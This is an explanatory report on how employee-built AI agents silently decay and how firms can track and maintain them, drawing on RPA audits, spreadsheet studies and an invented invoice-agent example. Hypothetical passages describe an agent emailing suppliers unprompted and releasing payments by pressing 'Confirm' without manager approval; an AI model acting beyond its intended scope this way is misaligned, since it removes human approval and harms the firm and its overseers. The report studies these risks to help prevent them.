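# The maintenance and silent decay of AI agents built by employees

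## What employee-built agents are and how they decay

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do next and then does it in other software, for example by opening a mailbox, looking up a record, filling in a form or sending a reply. IBM describes agents as systems that "make decisions and take actions with minimal human input". An employee-built agent is one set up by someone whose job is not software. The employee usually builds and runs it on a no-code or low-code platform, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio or OpenAI's ChatGPT, by describing the task in ordinary language and choosing most of the rest from menus.

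The employee who builds an agent controls its instructions, but other people control the AI model, the company systems the agent reads and the permissions it runs under, and they change these for their own reasons. An agent can therefore get worse or less safe even when its instructions stay the same, often without an error message.

Building an agent has become very easy. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI launched workspace agents, which colleagues can share inside a company's ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a user describes a job or uploads a file, and ChatGPT works out the steps, connects the tools and tests the agent. OpenAI's accounting team built one that prepares journal entries and reconciliations for the month-end close. At the software company Rippling, a sales consultant built an agent that researches accounts and posts deal briefs,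 without help from an engineering team. OpenAI, which sells the product, chose these success stories, so they show what is possible but may not be typical.

### How common they are

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell AI tools, advice or security. The consultancy EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at firms with more than US$1 billion in revenue. Two-thirds of the firms let employees develop or deploy agents independently in some form. Of those, 60% had formal, organisation-wide policies for it, so roughly a quarter of all the firms surveyed allowed it without such a policy. EY's figures for the United Kingdom were slightly lower, at 64% and 53%.

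There is some evidence of use as well as permission. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) draws on the company's own usage records for November 2025, which cover agents made with its two low-code building tools. An agent counts as active after a single conversation or automatic run in 28 days, which is a low threshold, and the records do not show the job titles of the people who used the tools. Steele's *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (2026) reports a survey that the automation company Zapier paid for. Among 513 US managers at large organisations, 71% said in September 2026 that their organisation had agents in production, up from 40% a year earlier. In finance departments, use rose from 24% to 41%. Those figures include agents that professionals built or vendors supplied.

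Surveys give very different figures for how many workers build agents. Clutch, a directory of business service providers, surveyed over 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. According to *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026), 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded, which would mean that about six in ten have built one. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), from June, found that 13% of workers build AI automations. Section sells AI training, and the report's January edition surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with at least 1,000 staff. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), which surveyed 20,000 people who already use AI at work, classes 16% as advanced users, who run multi-step workflows with agents and build systems of several agents.

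Part of the gap probably comes from confusion about the word "agent". Fewer than one in ten of Section's respondents could say even roughly what an agent is, and 52% of the 11,749 white-collar workers BCG surveyed for *AI at Work* (2026) had only a limited understanding of the term. Kotnala (2026), in *Agents turn employees into software producers*, partly blames vendors, who use the word for almost anything beyond a chat window. A worker who has saved a favourite prompt may well tell a survey that they have built an agent. The EY figure is safer to rely on because an executive can answer a question about company policy without deciding what counts as an agent. The share of workers who build agents that act in company systems is likely closer to Section's figure than to Clutch's.

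### The parts of an agent

This report uses an invented example from here on. An accountant at a manufacturing firm builds an agent to handle the 400 supplier invoices that arrive by email each week. For each invoice, the agent reads the attachment, finds the matching purchase order (the firm's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and drafts a payment for a person to approve. In the first weeks, the accountant checks every draft by hand and finds errors in about 5% of them, or 20 a week. The errors are misread amounts, invoices matched to the wrong order and payments drafted twice.

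| Part | In the invoice agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model: the general-purpose AI model, run by an outside provider, that the agent calls to read, decide and write | Reads the invoice, chooses the order, writes the draft | The provider and the platform's maker |
| Written instructions | A page of plain English, including "flag any difference above 2%" | The accountant |
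| Reference files | A spreadsheet of suppliers, bank details and tax codes | Whoever keeps the supplier records |
| Connectors: the links through which the agent reads from or acts in other systems | Links to the mailbox, the purchasing system and the payment system | The platform's maker and the firm's IT staff |
| Credentials: the account whose permissions the connectors use | The accountant's own login | IT administrators |
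| Trigger: the event that starts a run | A new message in the invoices mailbox | The accountant, and in effect anyone who writes to that address |

The accountant fully controls only the instructions. Some platforms also give the agent a memory. OpenAI's workspace agents retain what they have learned from earlier work and users' corrections. OpenAI expects this to improve the agents with use, but gives no measurements. Memory can also lead an agent to apply a correction meant for one supplier to all the others.

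Companies automated invoice processing long before AI agents. One older method is robotic process automation (RPA), in which software robots follow fixed rules to click and type in existing applications. An RPA robot for the same job would copy the number from a set position on the invoice into a set field on the payment screen, and it would need a new rule for a supplier whose invoices had a different layout. Another method is the low-code application, which an employee assembles with little or no programming from ready-made parts, such as a form for the order number, a rule that compares the two amounts, and an approval button. In both cases a person chose every rule, and the same input gives the same result until somebody changes a rule or an underlying system.

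The agent doesn't need a rule for each layout and can usually handle a crooked scan from an unfamiliar supplier, which is most of its appeal. But the matching happens inside a model whose workings nobody at the firm wrote or can inspect. When a field is missing, an RPA robot often halts, but a model tends to fill in the most likely value and continue. Robots can also fail silently if a different number appears in the expected position. Many systems combine the two approaches. Steele describes a support process in which an agent classifies each ticket and fixed rules then send billing disputes to a person.

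### Six things that change while nobody edits the agent

A loud failure stops the run or produces an error message. In a silent failure, the run finishes normally, but the result is wrong or the agent has taken a wrong action. The accountant's 20 bad drafts a week are silent failures, and they were there from the start. Silent decay is an increase in silent failures over time, even though nobody has edited the agent. If the accountant's rate rose gradually from 5% to 8%, 12 more of the 400 drafts would be bad, and a busy reviewer could easily miss the increase.

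Jay Raval, a technology entrepreneur who builds small tools of this kind, told Kotnala that maintaining them is fairly light work: "an API might break and I just have to fix the API". (An API is the interface through which one program communicates with another.) This kind of failure is often quick to repair because it is easy to notice. Counting only such failures makes it easy to underestimate how much upkeep the tools need.

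Changes to the model can cause obvious or silent failures. Providers withdraw old models, and platforms move agents to newer ones, sometimes automatically. If a model disappears without a replacement, the agent stops and the accountant notices within the hour. A replacement usually goes unnoticed. Suppose the old model read 03/04/2026 on a British invoice as 3 April and the new one reads it as 4 March. Every draft still looks complete, but the due date for that invoice is about a month early.

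An agent's reference data can become outdated. For example, a supplier switches banks and a clerk updates the purchasing system, but the agent still reads a spreadsheet that the accountant exported in the spring. It drafts a correctly formatted payment for the right amount to the old account. If the supplier has closed that account, the bank may reject the transfer and reveal the error, but an outdated tax code would not cause a rejection.

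The connected systems produce most of the errors people see. An upgrade renames a field, the connector can no longer find it, and the run fails. Other upgrades leave the connection working but change the data it carries. If the purchasing system stops including tax in order totals, an invoice no longer agrees with its order. The agent may then flag hundreds of differences, which somebody will notice, or match the invoice to another order from the same supplier whose total happens to fit.

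How noticeable a permission change is depends on whether it removes, narrows or widens the agent's access. When an administrator removes all access, the agent usually reports that it cannot open the system. Partial removal is harder to notice. If the login can now see only one department's orders, the agent searches those and picks the nearest match. Wider access rarely produces a warning, because systems don't raise an error when a user can open more than before.

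The people who build an agent and check its work also change. The accountant knew that one supplier bills a deposit and a balance under the same order number, and she always corrected those drafts, but her successor approves them uncorrected. If IT closes the accountant's login when she leaves, the connectors fail visibly, but if the login stays open, the agent keeps running with no one responsible for it.

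Reviewers also become less careful over time. Suppose the reviewer at first catches 18 of the 20 bad drafts each week, but catches only 10 after half a year of seeing mostly correct ones. The firm now sends ten wrong payments a week instead of two, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. It is uncertain how far this happens with agents, but Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), based on a probability sample of 1,106 employed US adults, offers a hint. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits at most, and substantially reworked or redid only 5%. However, the survey covered AI help with work tasks in general, and light editing may simply mean that the output was good.

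Finally, the agent's purpose can change. The accountant built the agent for ordinary invoices, but because it works, colleagues begin to forward credit notes, which record money the supplier owes the firm. The agent has no instructions for credit notes and drafts payments for some of them. If 40 credit notes arrive each week and the agent gets half of them wrong, its weekly errors double from 20 to 40, about 9% of 440 documents, even though it handles the original invoices as well as before. This failure is nearly always silent because the model can still read a document of the wrong type. Platforms encourage people to extend agents to new uses. OpenAI, for example, suggests that teams duplicate a successful agent for new workflows.

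### Lost quality and unsafe drift

The examples so far mostly concern worse work, such as wrong dates, amounts, and matches. Unsafe drift is silent decay in which the agent starts taking actions it was not meant to take or accessing data it should not access. Worse work and unsafe drift need different checks because either can occur without the other.

Suppose a new model misreads more scans and the bad drafts climb from 20 a week to 48, or 12%. The agent still opens the same three systems and leaves every payment for a person to approve. The firm has a quality problem, possibly an expensive one, but the agent has stayed within its bounds.

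Suppose instead that the new model is better at matching and more likely to act without being asked. When an invoice lacks an order number, the agent emails the supplier to ask for one. The mailbox connector had always allowed sending, but the old model had never used it. Errors fall from 5% to 3%, and anyone who scores the agent on its drafts would call the change an improvement. But the agent is now emailing outsiders in the firm's name, which the accountant never intended, and nobody reviews those emails.

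What an agent can reach may change even if its model doesn't. Braintree's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026), a press release from a South African firm that sells Microsoft consulting, describes how this works in Copilot Studio. An agent that draws on a SharePoint site (Microsoft's system for shared documents) shows each user only what that user may open. If someone has shared a site with salary data too widely, the agent will accurately answer salary questions for everyone who can open it. The invoice agent is more exposed because it runs on the accountant's login. If her role expands to include payroll, a colleague who can question the agent might see payroll records through it, even though its error rate is still 5%.

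In the Clutch survey, Tilo writes, 70% of employees said that their agent had produced inaccurate or misleading information, 49% said it had sent something it should not have, and 42% said it had deleted or changed something it should not have. The percentages do not separate faults present on the first day from faults that developed later, so they cannot show how much of this is decay. Igor Epshteyn, who runs the software company Coherent Solutions, recommends in Clutch's report that an agent be able to draft messages but not send them, which limits the harm from either kind of fault. The accountant's agent already works that way for payments, though not for email.

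## What maintenance has cost for software robots, low-code applications and spreadsheets

Some software robots and staff-made spreadsheets have run long enough for auditors and researchers to examine them, but the evidence is patchy. Few organisations recorded what their robots cost to maintain, and many of the available figures come from firms that sell robots or want to replace them. Two US government agencies offer some of the most detailed evidence, because their auditors checked the savings the agencies had announced.

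### Two federal programmes and their missing hours

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the US government, started its robotic process automation (RPA) programme in 2018. Its financial report for 2020 stated that more than 70 robots allowed it to "reclaim more than 240,000 work hours every year". That is roughly 3,400 hours per robot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. The robots may well have saved time, but in November 2023 the agency's independent auditor, its Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed.

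The auditors recommended that GSA check whether its robots work as intended, with objective and auditable measures of the hours saved. They also told it to track what each robot costs to develop, so that it could calculate a return on investment. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) found in June 2026 that the agency had carried out both recommendations. The reviewers relied on documents from the finance office, meetings with its managers and some limited testing. They gave no new figure for hours saved, so the old claim still has no audited replacement. (A separate audit from 2024, GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program*, deals with security.)

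The IT office of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported 14 robots in production in March 2022, saving 13,644 hours a year. When auditors asked the offices that had ordered the robots, the users could account for seven robots and about 1,015 hours, or 7% of the reported savings, according to HUD OIG's *HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023). Of the other seven robots, offices had abandoned two without ever using them and had not yet started using three finished ones. The last two ran as part of another robot's process, but the IT office had counted them separately.

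The IT office had used the time savings that the offices estimated before development, and had never checked them afterward. One robot was expected to save 2,100 hours a year by emailing a survey to grant recipients, but the department then cut back the project and the expected saving fell to 24 hours. Another was expected to save 9,100 hours on a financial audit, but it took about three years to build, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. Somebody also recorded 500 hours for each of three billing robots, although that was the estimate for all three combined.

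HUD's auditors cited GSA as an example of what RPA could achieve, with a reported 430,000 hours a year from more than 100 robots. They said in a footnote that they had not checked the figure. GSA's own auditor published its finding nine months later.

HUD had no complete cost figures either, but the auditors obtained partial ones for three robots. The amounts below include only contractor costs, not staff time, licences or computing.

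| Robot's task | Contractor cost (at least) | Expected saving per year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email staff who are late with security training | $489,885 | 100 hours | Took over 18 months to build; nobody had used it in production |
| Reassign employees' roles in an IT system | $408,238 | 316 hours | Completed |
| Email notices to grant recipients | $104,811 | 80 hours | The office judged it impractical after more than a year of development |

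HUD OIG calculated that over five years of use, the role-changing robot would cost about $250 for each hour saved, and the one for training reminders about $980. An ordinary spreadsheet and email program could probably have sent those reminders, and the grant office already had a mail merge that did its job.

Most of that money went on building. HUD stopped paying for upkeep when it let its dedicated RPA contract lapse in March 2022, though it planned to keep the software licences. The contract had cost about $1.2 million in its first year. HUD's own staff had little RPA training and could not properly maintain the existing robots if one stopped working or needed a change. Only two federal employees managed the programme, and both had other duties.

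The robots' software could log every run centrally, but HUD was not storing the logs, and neither its officials nor the contractor administering the system knew this. The IT office therefore did not know that offices had stopped using two robots and that a third was running in a test environment. One user reported that a working robot gave inaccurate results and said the office might go back to doing the job by hand.

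Contractors built HUD's robots, and the offices that needed them mainly described the work and helped with testing. An accountant who builds an agent for her own invoices notices quickly if it is useless, so the gap between claimed and real savings may be smaller for employee-built agents. But she is also less likely to keep logs than a funded government programme, and HUD's programme did not keep them.

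### One robot at a hospital and one at an invoicing firm

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) describes two organisations that each spent more than a year on an RPA pilot and then decided not to extend it. The figures come from interviews with the people in charge.

The hospital wanted to automate billing work, such as checking patients' insurance and processing claims. Getting a robot running took about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars. The robot handled two narrow tasks, for one insurer and one department, and saved about 0.2 of a full-time post, or one day a week. Quarterly updates to the patient-record system and constant changes to insurers' websites broke it, and the hospital eventually had to develop a custom API to make it more reliable. The hospital had no staff to spare for monitoring the robot, so it paid the vendor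 to do so, and its own managers still reviewed the outputs by hand. If those reviews took more than a day a week in total, and the estimated saving did not already account for them, the hospital lost time on the robot.

The invoicing firm, a large company that sells to other businesses, got much more from its robot. Five full-time staff working with it could do what had taken 20. The firm paid $150,000 to the RPA vendor and $100,000 to outside consultants, and three full-time staff worked on connecting the robot to the firm's systems. The robot launched more than 12 months after the first contract was signed. It was 60% accurate at launch and took six more months of corrections to reach 95%. For the accountant's 400 invoices a week, 60% accuracy would mean 160 errors and 95% would mean 20, the same number her agent made when she began using it.

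A wrongly processed invoice could cost this firm tens of thousands of dollars, so it assigned two full-time staff to watch the robot continuously. They fixed bugs, added new invoice formats and inspected outputs. An outside firm also reviewed batches by hand. It is unclear whether the two were among the five, but either way upkeep took about an eighth of the staff time that the robot freed. That is a good return, but the firm turned down further robots because the implementation had been so painful, and only about half of the other workflows it wanted to automate looked feasible.

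I would not generalise far from these two cases.

 

Wornow and colleagues were proposing their own replacement for RPA, ECLAIR, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. They picked these two organisations from a larger set of interviews to illustrate RPA's limits. All the figures for the invoicing firm come from its head of revenue operations. The paper also cites returns of 30% to 200% for robots with a narrow job.

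### Why robots need so much upkeep

A software robot works through screens that other people redesign, so much of its maintenance depends on when they make changes. Four Dutch organisations tried to prepare for these changes: Rabobank, a smaller bank, the postal company PostNL and the municipality of Rotterdam. All four let business units build robots with support from a central team, or were moving towards doing so. The smaller bank persuaded its software suppliers to announce changes two months in advance. It could not always get such a promise, especially for external websites, which also kept breaking the hospital's robot.

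The maintenance burden grows with the number of robots. Robots are quick to build, so an organisation can have dozens before anyone has planned who will repair them. One organisation with more than a thousand robots ended up staffing a control room around the clock to watch them. The consultancy McKinsey warns in *To succeed with bots, humans need to play a bigger role* that once robots number in the hundreds, application updates, security patches and process changes all arrive at once, and without clear rules about who does what, the backlog could halt every robot. The article is opinion and gives no data on maintenance, but HUD's experience supports several of its points.

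Companies often hire an outside firm to build robots quickly and leave out the employees who will have to maintain them, so those employees don't know the code or the assumptions behind it. Ownership can also be unclear. The automation team configured the robot and the business unit depends on it, so each may believe the robot belongs to them. McKinsey also observes that because robots look easy to change, people request many changes that add little value. An agent with instructions in plain English looks even easier to change.

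The Dutch organisations' remedies are familiar from software development. The central team sets common standards for code, documentation and testing. Builders share ready-made parts, so when the accounting system's login screen changes, repairing one part fixes every robot that uses it. Rabobank assigned a coordinator from the central team to follow each business unit's work while the unit was still building its robots. Before a robot goes live, the central team reviews how robust it is and how well it will withstand later changes.

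It also helps to ask a software architect whether a robot is the right tool before building one. An architect would probably have rejected HUD's half-million-dollar reminder emails. RPA specialists broadly agree on these measures, but they base this on experience and judgement. Showing how much the measures save would require comparing repair hours with and without them.

### Where the "$3 to $4 per $1 of licence" comes from

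Articles about RPA often give a ratio for its hidden costs. *The Real Cost of RPA*, published by Kognitos, which sells an AI replacement for software robots, puts consulting and maintenance at $3.41 to $4.00 for every $1 of licence fees and calls this a permanent tax. The software company Prioxis gives $3 to $4 for consulting, development and upkeep. Neither ratio is a measurement, which limits its use in budgeting for agents.

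They probably go back to the analyst firm HFS Research. An infographic from another vendor, Blueprint's *How much does RPA really cost*, credits HFS with the finding that licences make up only 25% to 30% of the cost of RPA. The same share appears in HFS Research's *Making Sense of Nonsensical RPA Software Pricing*, which introduces it with the words "in our view". Interviews with 359 heavy users of RPA were available for the article, but for this figure it cites a chart of worldwide spending on robot software and services. Nobody appears to have added up what individual companies paid.

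The vendors also seem to have confused the total cost with the cost on top of the licence. If licences are 25% to 30% of the total, every $1 of licence comes with $3 to $2.33 of other costs, making a total of $4 to $3.33. Prioxis presents roughly that total as the extra cost. Kognitos gives up to $4.00 "more" in one sentence and a total of about four times the licence fee in another on the same page.

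Kognitos's $3.41 figure probably comes from an HfS forecast, though Kognitos names no source and the match could be a coincidence. *Automation and Professional Services* (Jones, 2017) reproduces the forecast, which predicted that customers worldwide would spend $232 million on RPA software and $790 million on RPA services in 2020, or $3.41 on services for every dollar spent on software. The ratio varies by year in the same forecast and is $2.71 for 2016 and $3.50 for 2021.

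HfS's "services" were mostly the work of setting up robots. Horses for Sources' *The Robotic Process Automation market will reach $443 million this year*, a post on the firm's blog, defines them as implementation and consulting to build RPA capabilities. A later Horses for Sources post, *2018*, attributes close to three-quarters of spending on robot software and services to strategy, design, transformation and implementation. Many customers in a fast-growing market are still building, which pushes the ratio up. It would be higher still if it counted work by a company's own employees, such as the two people who watched the invoicing firm's robot.

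If a full-time post costs $100,000 a year and the invoicing firm's $150,000 vendor contract renews annually at the same price, the consultants and three staff would cost $400,000 in the first year, or $2.67 for each $1 paid to the vendor. In later years, the two people watching the robot would cost $200,000 a year, or $1.33 per $1. The market figures leave out this recurring cost because it is all staff time.

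According to an IDC study on the website of UiPath, a major RPA vendor, the surrounding trade in hardware, software, services, consulting and distribution is five times as large as UiPath itself. This ratio is larger than the previous one, but it also compares revenues and does not measure the cost of keeping a robot working.

### Spreadsheets and low-code applications

Spreadsheets resemble employee-built agents more closely in one way, because the people who build them usually need them for their own work and are rarely programmers. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii pooled audits of spreadsheets in real use and found errors in roughly nine out of ten. In experiments, people typically made mistakes in a few per cent of the cells they filled in. These results are consistent with each other. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance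 of containing at least one error, and at 3% the chance is 95%. Many of these errors are small, and counting faulty spreadsheets does not measure the damage they cause.

Spreadsheets built by staff also last. Felienne Hermans and colleagues interviewed employees of the Dutch asset manager Robeco in 2011 and found that their spreadsheets stayed in use for about five years on average, with around a dozen users each. Most users had not built the spreadsheet, and over five years tax rates, product lists and the builder's job can all change. The study covered only one company, but it suggests that a tool someone builds for their own convenience can stay in use after they leave the job.

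The best-known example of a quiet spreadsheet error comes from JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives that its London unit traded. The bank's own inquiry found that the unit had introduced a new model for estimating how much it could lose on a bad day. The model ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

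The spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, so every result was half as large as it should have been. For a rate that moved from 100 to 110, it gave 4.8% instead of 9.5%. This made markets look calmer and the traders' positions look safer than they were. The loss came from the positions, but the error helped hide the danger. No error message appeared because dividing by a sum is valid arithmetic.

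The spreadsheet errors Panko studied and those at JPMorgan were silent failures, but people mostly made them while building the spreadsheets, so they are weak evidence about decay. They do show that staff-built software can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing, even when every formula can be inspected.

The RPA cases provide some indirect evidence about low-code applications, since RPA tools are often low-code products themselves. Such tools can still need someone who knows them well. The invoicing firm's staff had to learn the vendor's own low-code toolkit, and the steep learning curve was one of the main difficulties of setting up the robot.

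That becomes a problem when the maker leaves. The accountant's successor could open a low-code invoice application and find the rule that flags differences above 2%, but not why the threshold is 2% or for which suppliers the accountant quietly ignored it. HUD had a similar problem when its contract ended. It could keep the licences but had nobody who could reliably change the robots. It then considered letting each office build its own, with limited oversight from the IT office. That would have put the knowledge closer to the work, but also created many more makers who might leave.

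### What carries over to agents

Agents should need fewer repairs after cosmetic changes. An agent that reads a screen can usually find a button that has moved, and one that works through a connector doesn't need the screen. (The hospital's custom API gave it some of the connector's benefit without AI.) Kognitos promises that its agents will eliminate the vast majority of repair requests, but it offers no measurements. In its example, a button's label changes from "Submit" to "Confirm". An RPA robot crashes, while the agent infers that the button still has the same purpose and continues.

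The agent would usually be right to press "Confirm" in place of "Submit". But suppose "Submit" used to send a payment to a manager for approval, and after an upgrade "Confirm" releases the money. The robot would stop, and somebody would call the IT department as unpaid invoices piled up. The agent would press "Confirm" and release the payment without the manager's approval.

However, people do not always notice when a robot stops. HUD's IT office did not know that at least two of its robots were not working. People notice when they are waiting for the result, as suppliers are for payment, but few people wait for a reminder about security training. Agents are more likely to guess where a robot would stop, but robots can also keep running and produce wrong results. The invoicing firm's robot got 40% of its work wrong at launch, and one of HUD's was in use while giving inaccurate results.

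Checking is the maintenance work most likely to carry over to agents, and it may grow. A robot with a bad rule makes the same mistake every time. If it misreads one supplier's layout, all of that supplier's invoices are wrong, so a reviewer who opens any one of them will find the fault and can fix it by correcting the rule. An agent's errors can be more scattered. If 5% of the accountant's 400 drafts are wrong at random, a reviewer who opens ten of them has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors. Rewording the instructions to fix one case may also change how the agent handles others.

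A model could do some of the checking. Wornow and colleagues tested whether ECLAIR could judge if a workflow had finished successfully, and about one in ten of the workflows it passed had not. In a separate test, they gave ECLAIR written instructions for 30 web tasks that an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed, and it completed 40% of them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models should do much better on both tests. A company that relies on such a checker would still need to find out how often it passes bad work.

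None of the older evidence covers the cost of a change of model. A spreadsheet formula or a robot's rule stays the same until somebody edits it, but an outside provider can replace the model that makes an agent's decisions, and the agent's owner then has to retest it. The RPA figures could therefore understate the upkeep of an agent, even if agents need almost no repairs when screens and buttons change.

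The management problems apply most directly to agents, because they had little to do with the technology. GSA and HUD announced savings they had not measured, and HUD lost the people who could maintain its robots. In June 2024 the research firm Forrester warned builders not to repeat the mistakes of RPA with agents. Plain-English instructions may make handovers easier because a successor can read them, but they help only with what the builder wrote down. The accountant's instructions, for example, left out the supplier that splits its bills in two.

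Four of HUD's robots were expected to save less than 30 hours a year each, and robots with such small savings could become more common now that an employee can build a similar agent in an afternoon without a contractor. Checking an agent for half an hour a week takes 26 hours a year. Even if the agent looks like a clear gain when it is built, that leaves less than four hours of savings a year to cover building it, repairing it and dealing with model changes.

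## Recording which agents exist, who owns them and what they can reach

An organization must know that an agent exists before it can test it ahead of a model change or close its access when its maker leaves. The first job in maintaining employee-built agents is therefore to keep a register, a single list of every agent, which people other than the makers can open. A list of names is not enough. HUD's IT office, for example, had a list of its robots' names but did not know which robots people used.

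### What an entry contains

A spreadsheet is enough for a few dozen agents. This is an example entry for the accountant's invoice agent, assuming she built it in Copilot Studio.

| Field | Entry | Update it when |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The accountant | She changes job or leaves |
| Deputy | A colleague in accounts payable who can edit the agent | The colleague changes job or leaves |
| Purpose and limits | Drafts payments for supplier invoices, for a person to approve. Not for credit notes. Must not email suppliers | Colleagues start using it for something else |
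| Model and version | "Model A", version of 12 August 2026 | The platform or the provider changes the model |
| Connectors | Invoices mailbox (read and send), purchasing system (read), payment system (create drafts) | Somebody adds, removes or reconnects one |
| Reference files | Supplier spreadsheet, exported 14 April 2026 | Supplier records change |
| Whose permissions it runs under | The accountant's own login, stored in all three connectors | Her access changes |
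| Last test | 9 November 2026, 38 of 40 past invoices correct | After each test |
| Next review | 8 February 2027 | After each review |

Filling in the entry already reveals some problems. The agent must not email suppliers, yet its mailbox connector lets it send email. The supplier spreadsheet was seven months old at the last test. The agent also depends on one employee's login.

The deputy is there in case the owner leaves. If a firm has 200 agents with one owner each, and 15% of its staff leave in a year, about 30 agents lose their owner. If every agent also has a deputy, and people leave independently of each other, only four or five lose both. Colleagues on the same team often leave together, so the real number would be somewhat higher. The estimate also excludes people who change jobs within the firm.

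Braintree recommends writing down two more things before a maker shares an agent: what its log captures and for how long, and which business metric the agent should improve. The log details matter because logs can be incomplete. Copilot Studio records administrative changes by default, but the text of conversations is stored in a separate tool, and some channels produce no log. A register should also name someone who can open the log. GSA failed to arrange this access for its software robots.

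### The GSA security audit

As of December 2022, GSA had counted 119 active robots and 24 decommissioned ones, and it had a written security policy for them. Its Office of Inspector General spent October 2022 to March 2024 auditing whether the agency followed that policy, and published the result in August 2024. The office separately found that GSA lacked evidence for its claimed savings.

The policy required three kinds of check, and GSA carried out none of them. Baseline monitoring was supposed to alert managers if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it should, but the programme never built it. The "custodians", the employees who ran the robots, were supposed to review activity logs every week, but they had no access to them. The programme was also supposed to review each robot once a year and approve it for further use, but it did not complete those reviews.

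Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, while the audit was under way, GSA published a revised policy without any of the three checks. The managers' objection was reasonable for the weekly reviews, since 119 robots would need about 6,200 a year, which would take up most of a full-time job at 15 minutes each. GSA also dropped the annual reviews, which would have numbered only 119 a year.

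The auditors then read the security plans for the 16 computer systems used by a sample of 20 active robots. A system's security plan should list everything that connects to it. None of the 16 plans described the robots' access as the policy required. Seven did not mention robots at all, and ten did not list and authorise the non-human accounts that robots ran under. The auditors chose the robots by judgement rather than at random, so the proportions may not hold for the other five systems that robots used. When GSA learned of the gaps, it changed the requirement to update the plans into "suggested actions".

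The third problem was that people kept their access to retired robots. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 decommissioned robots, and 55 of them kept their access past the 14-day limit that the auditors took from the agency's access policy. Two custodians kept access for more than four months to a robot that handled social security numbers, and seven kept it for almost ten months to another that handled similar personal data. Eight custodians still had access when the auditors asked, and GSA then removed it promptly. The programme's director said that the programme had not removed the 13 developers' access to any decommissioned robot. The director said that nobody had thought about how to retire robots when setting up the programme. Staff had requested removals informally, and the programme could not produce proof that anyone had removed the access of three custodians.

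GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It said the policy changes "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis". The auditors answered that GSA had eliminated requirements when they pointed out that it was not meeting them. GSA also objected that its access policy only requires staff to notify account managers within 14 days, and that it reduces the risk by promptly switching off unneeded robots. The policy as the auditors quote it does refer to notification, so that objection has some force, but it does not explain why access lasted ten months. GSA acknowledged that its practices needed to improve and promised to make the security plans cover robots again.

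The auditors reported no misuse of the leftover access. They found rules that were written down but not followed, and a register of agents can fail in the same way if it requires more checks than staff have time for or assigns them to people who lack the access to do them. A firm with 200 agents and one part-time administrator would do better to promise one review a year and carry it out.

### Whose access an agent uses

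A Copilot Studio agent can require each user to sign in to a connected system, so that it can open only what that user can open. The maker can instead store her own credentials in the connector, and everyone who uses the agent then works through her account. Microsoft allows both by default but warns that stored credentials could let a user retrieve data or take actions that only the maker's account permits. It suggests the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as looking up a support team's phone number by postal code, and the user's own permissions when only certain people should see the data.

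Payments are not low-risk, so on that advice the invoice agent should use its users' permissions. But each run starts when an email arrives, and nobody is there to sign in. Microsoft now offers a switch that blocks stored credentials. Its general release is set for 25 August 2026, according to a notice reposted by the IT firm Itelio. It is off by default. Turning it on affects every agent in the chosen environment (a separate area within a company's account) at once, and Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail. If an IT department turned it on to protect payroll data, the invoice agent would also fail when the next email arrived.

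IT could instead create a separate account for the agent, with permission only to read the mailbox and the purchase orders and to create draft payments. The switch blocks every kind of stored credential, so it would still stop the agent. The two setups work differently when the accountant moves or leaves.

| Event | Agent uses each user's permissions | Agent uses the accountant's stored login | Agent uses a separate account |
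|---|---|---|---|
| She moves to payroll | Its reach does not change | Its reach changes with hers, and it may lose the purchase orders or gain payroll records | Its reach does not change |
| She leaves and IT closes her login | It keeps working for everyone else | Its connectors fail | It keeps running |
| She leaves and her login stays open | It keeps working for everyone else | It keeps running on a former employee's account | It keeps running |

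Running an agent with each user's own permissions protects data best, but the agent can easily become orphaned because nothing breaks when its maker leaves. A separate account carries the same risk. If the agent uses its maker's stored login, however, closing the maker's account causes failures that somebody will investigate.

Even that warning may not come if the maker has pasted an API key, a long password for software, into the agent's settings, because a key that is not tied to the maker's login works until somebody cancels it. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, which draws on the environments of the security firm's own customers, reports that 51% of custom chatbots' external actions use such fixed credentials. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the firm's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, plausibly explained that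 a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working and that most business users know no other method than passwords and keys. According to Obsidian Security's *Orphaned and Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026), companies routinely close the accounts of staff who leave, but almost none deal with the connections that those people's agents hold. Obsidian also sells security software and gives no figures for this claim, but GSA's experience was similar.

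### Finding agents that nobody registered

Makers will not register every agent, so somebody has to look for the rest. Four kinds of record help, and each has gaps.

| Where to look | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's administrator list | Agents on that platform, often with their maker and recent use | Agents on other platforms and on employees' own computers |
| Sign-in and token logs | Agents that sign in under their own identity | Agents that use a person's login or a fixed key, and agents that have not run recently |
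| Billing | Paid subscriptions and use that the vendor charges for by volume | Agents under a flat-rate licence, agents on free accounts, and unused agents |
| Connector grants | Outside applications that staff have allowed into mailboxes, calendars and files | Agents that rely on uploaded files or fixed keys |

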